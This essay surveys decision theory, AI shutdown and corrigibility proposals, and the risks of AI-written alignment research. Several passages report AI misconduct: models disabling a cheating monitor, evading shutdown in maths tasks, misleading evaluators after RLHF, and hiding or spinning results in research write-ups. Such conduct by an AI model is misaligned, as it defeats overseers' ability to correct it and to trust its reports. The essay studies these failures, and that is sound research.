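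LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, though they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. An updateless agent pays, as if it had agreed beforehand. It accepts that the coin landed tails, but this does not change which policy was best before the toss.

The calculation depends on which games the agent thought it might face. One of Nesov's readers imagined a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent expected to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. An updateless agent should therefore pay only if it thought Omega was at least about twice as likely as No-mega.

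Another puzzle, Parfit's hitchhiker, concerns a person dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. Someone who has already reached the city gains nothing by paying, but the driver leaves behind anyone who would refuse to pay for that reason. The table compares the theories' advice, based on Yudkowsky and Soares and on *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). Both works use a smoking case with the same structure as Nozick's gene case.

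| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| Nozick's gene | Graduate school | Baseball | Graduate school |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

An updateless agent treats the gene differently from the predictor because the gene does not forecast anyone's decision. One rule therefore gave all the answers its supporters wanted, which understandably felt like a breakthrough. Dai later commented that the theory had seemed to "elegantly solve several problems at once", including the problem that first led him to it, how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that functional decision theory resolved "a number of longstanding questions", but said they did not know whether it was the best possible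 theory, or even how to define "best". In its 2018 update, MIRI listed timeless decision theory and its two successors among its successes at deconfusion, which means making it possible to discuss a topic without talking nonsense.

The table shows that the rule fits the judgments of those who proposed it, but other people judge some of the cases differently. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent and the player could see the million, most people would take both, although many of them think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure, and that intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told deserve little trust. Their main argument is that agents who follow their theory tend to end up richer.

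### Whether functional decision theorists do better

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the functional decision theory paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz published the objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because blackmailers seldom bother with people who refuse. Schwarz considers this insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." But Schwarz concedes that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

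The claim about results doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to keep a secret that would cost the victim $1,000,000, and who writes only to people she expects to pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusers then lose $900 each on average, while payers lose $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even someone who has received the letter should refuse. Refusing is $100 better than paying by their measure, but $999,000 worse for someone who has received the letter. Schwarz thinks a theory of choice should be judged by how well people do in the situations they actually face, however they got there.

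Schwarz also describes a case in which functional decision theorists seem to do worse by either measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore tells him to have children, although doing so cannot affect whether he was born.

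A reader replied in 2019 that many of these cases are impossible. A perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who refuses, and the case of the father leads to an endless line of ancestors, each relying on the one before. If predictors can make mistakes, the reader added, functional decision theorists lose less often than they win. Schwarz answered that the cases did involve fallible predictors. He agreed that purely selfish functional decision theorists often do better on average, but did not accept this average as the test of rationality. One could also build agents that resist blackmail by giving them a sense of pride, without changing causal decision theory.

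Another defender, dxu, argued that a person who receives the letter may be a hypothetical version of the victim that the blackmailer is considering, in which case refusing would stop the real letter from going out. Schwarz replied that people know they are real, and that nothing they do could make them merely hypothetical.

Schwarz's more technical objection is that the theory requires people to imagine something impossible. A fixed mathematical function has only one output for a given input, so supposing that it had another is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the theory had recommended two boxes, box B would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars, or a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the lack of a good account of such suppositions is their theory's main drawback,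 but they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be false. But mathematicians do not know whether such a conjecture is false, whereas an agent may be able to work out what its own function will output. The theory still needs an account of what it could mean for that agent to imagine a different output.

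Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about Newcomb's problem. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, posted in August 2025, defends functional decision theory (FDT). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that both causal and evidential decision theory misrepresent how the prediction and the choice are connected.

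Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues instead that causal decision theory is right about every version of the problem. Neal describes predictors that could exist today, which would use statistical patterns in information such as a player's age or grades. Neal hopes it will be "clear to everyone" that players facing such a predictor should take both boxes. Even functional decision theorists might agree, since the predictor does not reproduce the player's reasoning.

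Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, players cannot tell whether they are the simulation or the real person. Suppose a player thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares about what the real person receives. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing the million to appear, so causal decision theory recommends it too. This resembles dxu's argument, but here the hypothetical player exists in the world as a simulation, which Schwarz's objection does not rule out. The argument works only for predictors that run conscious simulations, so it doesn't show that one should pay every reliable blackmailer or refuse them all.

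### Dai's second thoughts

By January 2024, Dai had written *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever*. Dai writes that there used to be one big open problem, how to choose between causal and evidential decision theory, and "now we have a whole bunch more". Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was even on the right track, and knew of no definitive solution to any of the problems the post lists.

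One problem concerns indexical values, which are preferences about "me", "here" or "now". Suppose a machine is about to turn a selfish person into two identical people. Beforehand, the person cares equally about both, and would want either one to give up $10 if the other would gain $100. Afterwards, each cares only about itself and keeps the $10. Someone who foresaw this would want to change their future values. Updateless decision theory avoids the conflict by assuming that agents don't have indexical values, but people do seem to have them.

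Another item, commitment races, comes from bargaining. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one commits to demanding $90, the other can only accept $10 or get nothing, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit to $90, neither gets anything. When agents can predict each other, one can commit first without acting earlier, by settling its demand before working out what the other will do. If it first learned that the other would insist on $90, it would be tempted to give in. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage. An updateless agent might try to ignore what it learns by reasoning, as it ignores the result of Omega's coin flip, but Dai writes that it is unclear how to make this work.

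Dai also includes logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if an algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Schwarz criticised this gap, and Yudkowsky left it open in the planning program in his account of free will. Dai adds that updateless decision theory assumes agents can read their own source code and work out mathematically how their decisions relate to those of others. Humans cannot do this, so it is unclear how they should follow the theory.

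The list also describes a population in which causal decision theorists come out ahead. Suppose that 90% of a large group are updateless agents and 10% are causal decision theorists, and nobody can tell which is which. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once, with these payoffs from Yudkowsky and Soares:

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
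| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The updateless agents know that most of the others reason as they do. If they all defect, everyone gets $1,000, so they cooperate, and average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. The causal decision theorists defect, and average 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. The updateless agents have chosen their best available policy but still end up poorer than the causal decision theorists. They can reply that causal decision theorists profit only because there are so few of them. But this reply weakens the argument that the correct theory is the one whose followers get richest.

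### A failed solution, or better questions

Some of this history supports the view that updateless decision theory was a failed solution. In the first post, Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a part of its program that estimates what would follow from each choice, and acknowledged that nobody knew how to handle the uncertainty involved. Eight years later, Yudkowsky and Soares still had no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and Dai's later list includes the same gap. The rule looked simple partly because it left the hardest work to this undefined subroutine. Turing's definition of a procedure, by contrast, was exact enough for others to derive its consequences and look for counterexamples.

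Dai suggests a more favourable reading, that the theory's achievement was to reveal how puzzling decision theory is. Dai thinks MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting the work this way instead of as a clear advance. Dai later called this criticism probably unfair, having not raised it when MIRI sent drafts of its papers.

New problems are a better sign of progress if they also arise for people who reject the theory that led to them. Some of the problems on Dai's list meet this standard. Selfish people who copied themselves would have conflicting values whichever decision theory they followed, and human negotiators already have reasons to commit before listening. But the need for agents to read their own source code comes from updateless decision theory itself. Whether logical counterfactuals are a more general problem is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares think causal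 decision theorists face a similar difficulty in a deterministic world, where only one action is really possible, but Schwarz disagrees. MIRI can reasonably count finding the more general problems as deconfusion, but some of the others may be confusions that come from the theory.

The distinction between actions and policies has held up better than the theory. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, and that this rule may differ from the one the agent should follow when it faces a choice. The sympathetic *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the theory's recommendations but bases them on something like cooperating with one's past self. On that view, a person may have a good reason to pay Omega even if that reason doesn't come from the best theory of choice. This makes the disagreement easier to understand,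 but a player facing Newcomb's boxes still has to decide whether to follow the policy that would have been best or take the extra $1,000.

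## Proposals for an AI that accepts being switched off

Soares and Yudkowsky also worked on how to design an AI that lets people switch it off, which sounds much easier than Newcomb's problem. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can usually achieve more while it is running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

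Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They ask for five things from an AI with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. Any AI systems it creates also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

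Two proposals for making an AI accept being switched off look obviously right once stated. One is to make the AI indifferent to whether its off button is pressed, and the other is to make it unsure what people want.

### Compensating the AI for being switched off

A programmer could reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. But the AI has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is smaller than what it expects from carrying on, and a reason to cause the press, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is larger. No fixed reward stays right for long, because what the AI expects from carrying on can change, for example if it wins the lottery.

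Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a reward that adjusts itself. Armstrong imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. If the AI values being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it gains nothing by seizing the detonator. Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, adapted the idea to a shutdown button. Let N measure how well the AI achieves its normal goal and S how well it shuts down. The AI then maximises U:

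- If nobody presses the button, U = N.
- If someone presses it, U = S + E(N | no press) − E(S | press).

E(N | no press) is the value of N that the AI expects, given what it has done so far, if nobody presses the button. If this is 10 and the AI expects a shutdown to be worth 1, the formula adds 9 after a press, so the AI expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues proved that such an AI shuts down after a press, and that it would not give up any of N just to make a press more or less likely.

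But the formula also refunds penalties that the AI ought to care about. Suppose the AI is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra work. With some illustrative numbers, the two options compare like this:

| Machines | Expected N if nobody presses | Expected S if someone presses | Compensation | Expected U either way |
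|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on command | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Keep going | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The AI chooses machines that keep going, which violates the fourth requirement. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to a million would not help, because the compensation would rise with it.

In another failure, the AI's normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An AI that just watches expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(N | no press) is 10, and the formula gives the AI an average of 10 after a press as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. In a more serious case, an AI that cannot reach its button might plan to do something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

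Armstrong had recommended tying the compensation to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI cannot change. A button that people or machines can press lacks this protection. Armstrong also wrote that "it feels evident" that an AI that rewrites itself would keep its indifference, unless it had some special reason not to, but then warned that this is "not automatically true". The warning was justified, because an AI that follows the 2015 formula would not accept even the smallest loss to keep its shutdown behaviour.

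The objections look obvious in retrospect too. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of the 2015 paper, presents its results as following straightforwardly from maximising expected utility and tells readers not to be surprised "if it seems simple". Both the proposal and its refutation can therefore seem plainly right to someone who has just understood them, but only the refutation has arithmetic that anyone can check.

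### Making the AI unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes the AI's goal instead of rewarding it for accepting shutdown. The AI tries to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the AI off.

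Suppose the AI thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI waits and the person knows the action's true value, the person allows it when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

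"The reason is simple," Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write. A rational person switches the AI off only when that is better for the person, which is also the AI's goal, so the AI can treat a press of the off switch as useful information. They proved that waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives if the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the AI also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

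The argument weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice at the same rate whether the action is good or bad. The results then depend on how confident the AI is that the action is good:

| AI's confidence | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time | Waiting is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
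| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Never strictly best |

An AI with a very unreliable overseer would switch itself off at 60% confidence, but would bypass the person and act at 95% or more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same tension in a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They point out that bypassing the person is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful.

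They also assumed that the AI can learn what the person wants only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already described an extreme case. An AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction, without knowing what produces it, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

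### When the AI is wrong about what people want

The off-switch theorem assumes that the AI considers the person's true preferences possible. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens when a programming error breaks this assumption. In Carey's game, a safe action is always worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and only the person knows which. In 10% of games, the AI's program has a plus sign in place of a minus, so when the risky action is worth −50, the AI values it at 54.

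The faulty AI is uncertain, as it should be under the theory, but it prefers the risky action in both of the cases it considers, so nothing the person says can change its choice. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, or an average of 2.5 per game. Since no game can gain more than 2, the person loses on average whatever they do.

Adding a shutdown instruction makes no difference if the AI can choose whether to follow it. Carey then tried several repairs:

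- **Forcing the AI to obey the instruction** works if the AI cannot avoid the button. The person always recommends the safe action and shuts down any AI that does something else, for an average gain of 0.9.
- **If the AI can find a way around the button**, the faulty AI takes it, and the person loses on average again.
- **A large reward for shutting down** makes even a working AI shut down at once, so it achieves nothing.
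- **A simple form of Armstrong's compensation** works if avoiding the button costs the AI a little, but fails if the AI gains a little, for example by reusing the button's parts.

Carey's examples do not refute the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. As with von Neumann's proof, the mathematics was valid and the problem was an assumption. The assumption matters a great deal because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers have made a mistake. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong.

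The original game also assumed that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one example, an AI has some code for deleting files, which was written for either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The AI knows which version the code was written for, and the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

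| Computer runs | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The person does better if the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, then, the AI sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person, to that person's benefit. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the AI wait less often, although it had seemed natural that a better-informed overseer would always get more deference.

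### Formal results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced designs that provably meet the 2015 requirements under stated conditions. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved that no single reward can satisfy all five if the AI maximises its total over time and can tamper with the reward. The paper's design therefore uses five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The scores' weights differ enough that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule. If the AI learns the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation still has an upper limit, which rises with the size of the errors.

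This AI meets the requirements by waiting for approval before every action. Carey had objected to a similar idea, arguing that constant deference removes the reason for giving an AI autonomy. Nayebi also proved that no program can determine, for every AI that someone might have tampered with, whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi regards the remaining difficulty as the ordinary machine-learning problem of measuring the five scores accurately. But Carey's sign error was a mistake of this kind, so much of the original problem may remain.

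Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give shutdown instructions absolute priority. The AI compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. They also prove that if people make mistakes, an AI will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. This confirms part of the 2016 idea, but uncertainty alone is not sufficient here.

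Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, returned to something close to Armstrong's compensation. The method can turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one:

1. Give the AI the option of refusing shutdown requests at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on blocking them.
2. For each action, have the AI predict how well its original goal would go if it took that action and refused all requests.
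3. Reward the AI immediately with the predicted value, plus a small bonus if it accepts requests.

For example, suppose going straight to a target would be worth 10 to an AI that refused requests, and a detour to block requests worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the best choice is to go straight there and accept any request, which earns 10.1.

This also deals with the coin problem. Hudson's formula is based on what would happen if the AI refused to shut down, whereas the 2015 formula was based on what to expect given that nobody had pressed the button. An AI that refuses to shut down expects 5 from the coin with or without the arm, so it has no reason to build the arm. Soares and colleagues had suggested that a change like this might help. Nayebi's impossibility proof doesn't apply, because Hudson's AI maximises an immediate reward instead of a total over time.

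Hudson proved that the method does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a change. But refusing requests must have no downside, and blocking them must have at least a small one. To ensure that the AI creates only corrigible successors, designers must also know which actions would create non-corrigible ones, and Hudson does not fully define those actions.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. The models learned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average, but the rate fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. They still cheated about 90% of the time, because a corrigible AI accepts correction but doesn't necessarily behave well before anyone corrects it. The experiment changed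 only the prompt, so it does not show that training would instil the goal reliably.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) makes the more unusual proposal of giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. In one version, people promise to switch the AI off if it does another task reasonably well. Such an AI has no reason to resist shutdown, but it might cause harm to get people to shut it down, which the third requirement was meant to prevent.

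### Whether real systems fit the assumptions

These proposals improved mainly because researchers wrote them as mathematics. There are several ways to calculate the compensation that would make an AI indifferent to being switched off, and they lead to different behaviour. Once the formula was explicit, a simple example with a coin and a mechanical arm exposed a flaw. But a proof cannot establish whether a real AI maximises anything like U, or how often its model of what people want contains an error like the one Carey describes.

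The same limit applies to theorems that make the problem look hard. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under a few conditions, an AI will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects when nobody does. One condition is that the AI doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out the request to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Likewise, an AI that cares about people's wishes would treat an urgent request as evidence of danger, and might dislike disobeying it.

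Thorstad concludes that anyone who expects an AI to resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe must assume it is badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them. This fairly describes what the theorem leaves unproved. But Carey's faulty AI is confused in just this way, and a clear request to shut down does not help. Whether real systems will have such faults depends on how training shapes them.

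Experiments give some limited evidence. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues had 13 language models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three leading models of 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when told exactly how to comply. The models may therefore have been trying to finish an assigned task rather than to stay on in general. Still, Benavoli and colleagues report that most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence.

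If resistance is rarer than the theorems suggest, some of the remedies may reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins in a two-step game and can press a button to extend it to five steps. The trained agent chooses each length half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers. Thorstad regards this as a serious loss of performance. But an agent that always chose the longer game would have the preference for longer runs that the training is meant to remove, so it may be hard to avoid the loss without giving up some safety.

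Researchers still disagree about which kind of AI to expect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems mostly treat their goals as settled, which would make the 2016 argument for deference largely irrelevant to them. It also acknowledges the rival view that rewarding deference in training could make deference stable. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, takes the formal results to mean that nobody can guarantee a shutdown from inside the AI. It recommends restricting what an AI can do and adding outside controls that work without its cooperation.

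## Conceptual research written by AI and judged by people

People wrote the proposals for an AI that accepts being switched off, and other people found the flaws in them. A leading plan for making much more capable AI safe is to leave a growing share of this work to AI systems. Developers train these systems partly by having people rate or compare answers, then making the preferred kinds of answer more common. An argument written by such a system may therefore feel obvious because it is right, or because the system has learned what readers find convincing.

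### A hundred convincing drafts

Suppose an AI writes 100 drafts, each proposing an answer to an open conceptual problem. Five are correct, and all five feel obvious to the researchers who read them. If 10% of the 95 wrong drafts also feel obvious, then about 34% of the drafts that feel obvious are correct (5 out of 14.5, on average). If further training makes the drafts more persuasive but no more accurate, so that 60% of the wrong ones feel obvious, that share falls to about 8% (5 out of 62).

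The likelihood ratio has dropped from 10 to about 1.7, but readers would not notice, because convincing drafts feel the same as before. Someone who learned from the first batch how far to trust that feeling would now trust it about four times too much.

Training might also make more of the drafts correct. But if 60% of the wrong drafts are convincing, 24 of the 100 drafts would have to be correct, instead of 5, for 34% of the convincing ones to be right. A system can therefore get much better at producing correct drafts while its convincing drafts become less likely to be correct.

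Choosing among drafts can do the same damage without any training. Suppose each wrong draft has a 10% chance of seeming obvious to readers, independently of the others. If an AI writes 20 wrong drafts, the chance that at least one seems obvious is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An AI that can predict readers' reactions could submit only that one. Human authors also drop drafts that don't satisfy them, but they rarely write 20 complete answers to the same question.

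Nguyen points out in *The Seductions of Clarity* that if a sense of clarity leads people to stop inquiring, anyone who can produce that sense can end an inquiry early. The sense is easier to produce if the idea does not have to be true. Nguyen compares clarity to sugar, whose sweetness was a decent guide to what was worth eating until manufacturers learned to supply it without the nutrition. One of his main examples is the conspiracy theory, which lets its followers feel that they are connecting facts, explaining new ones and passing the explanation on, as people who really understand something can. Another example is the numerical score, such as a grade average, which makes complicated things look easy to compare.

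Nguyen is mostly concerned with people and institutions that gain from ending an inquiry. But if raters prefer arguments that feel clear, training an AI on their approval will favour whatever produces that feeling, even if everyone involved wants the truth.

### How a safety assessment could mislead

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, apply this concern to the plan for automating alignment research. Under this plan, each generation of AI helps people investigate the next and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI doing the research is not scheming.

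Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which "human judgement is systematically flawed". The second condition matters because people can judge some things reliably without clear criteria, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, even though the rules for doing so are hard to write down. They are much less reliable at deciding what an honesty test on today's AI implies about a more capable successor. Researchers cannot safely put that successor in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure something else and judge how much it proves. If their judgments err in a consistent direction, an AI trained on them will learn to make the same error.

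Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in work by AI. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI can also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the AI being tested. If an argument relies on concepts no human can understand, reviewers may not be able to find its errors at all.

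Combining many pieces of evidence is also difficult because work by copies of one AI is likely to share the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten papers each report that an AI passed a test which a safe AI always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests depend on one assumption about how AI systems behave. If there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and every AI passes when it is false, the chance of scheming is about 17%. Even if each paper is sound given what it assumes, a reader convinced by all ten would be far too confident that the AI is safe.

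In most sciences, later work can correct such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, which physicists eventually abandoned. Nothing terrible happened in the meantime. But if developers wrongly conclude that a very capable AI is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

The comparison with human research is the least certain part of the argument. Academics also write to satisfy reviewers, and members of a philosophical school share assumptions much as copies of an AI do. Undetected errors are by definition hard to count, and nobody has counted them in either kind of work. But researchers have tested whether training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

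### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this standard method, developers build an automatic scorer that imitates human ratings, then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. The models were small even for 2024, but the experiment compared people's judgments with known right answers, which is rarely possible for conceptual work.

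In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the work came from before or after the training.

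After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its work, although the work was hardly more often correct. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. In one of the two reading rows below, the scorer imitated judgments of similar arguments, and in the other it imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. The last two columns give the highest possible likelihood ratio for approval, which assumes that evaluators accepted every correct answer.

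| Task | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Highest possible ratio before | Highest possible ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific scorer | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reading, general scorer | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

With the specific scorer, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, up from 42.9% and worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators had not become careless.

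The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one line of argument. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained model's arguments were probably easier to process, and evaluators were more often completely certain of wrong answers. The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, so the students relied on running simple tests, and some faulty programs passed every test they wrote. People can therefore approve work either because it seems clear or because its difficulty discourages them from looking closely.

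For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models gave more correct answers and were far less misleading when wrong. This suggests that the trouble came from rewarding approval rather than from training as such. But nobody can provide the same reward for an open conceptual problem, because the right answers aren't known.

The evaluators had only minutes, while researchers can spend weeks on an argument. The programming scorer also rewarded programs for passing two simple tests instead of using human ratings directly, though this roughly matched how people had judged programs in a pilot study. The effect might therefore be much larger or smaller for a philosopher reading a paper, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce it without anyone intending to mislead.

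### Research reports by recent models

Models have become far more capable since 2024, and some now carry out whole research projects. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested the quality of such projects in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement on a like-for-like comparison, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none.

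The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5's working notes described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups described in detail techniques that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those techniques were based on. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate. They judged that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but that a person would have to check each result carefully.

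The checkers could compare each write-up with the scores and the model's notes. A philosophical essay can mislead in similar ways, for example by presenting an old idea as new or leaving out the best objection, but readers have no score to compare it with.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported how well models did the group's own work, judged by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. This is a conceptual mistake about what the data mean, and the report would look fine to a reader who did not check the set-up.

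Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

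There is a little evidence about philosophy itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). METR's researchers also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and considered none of the designs useful.

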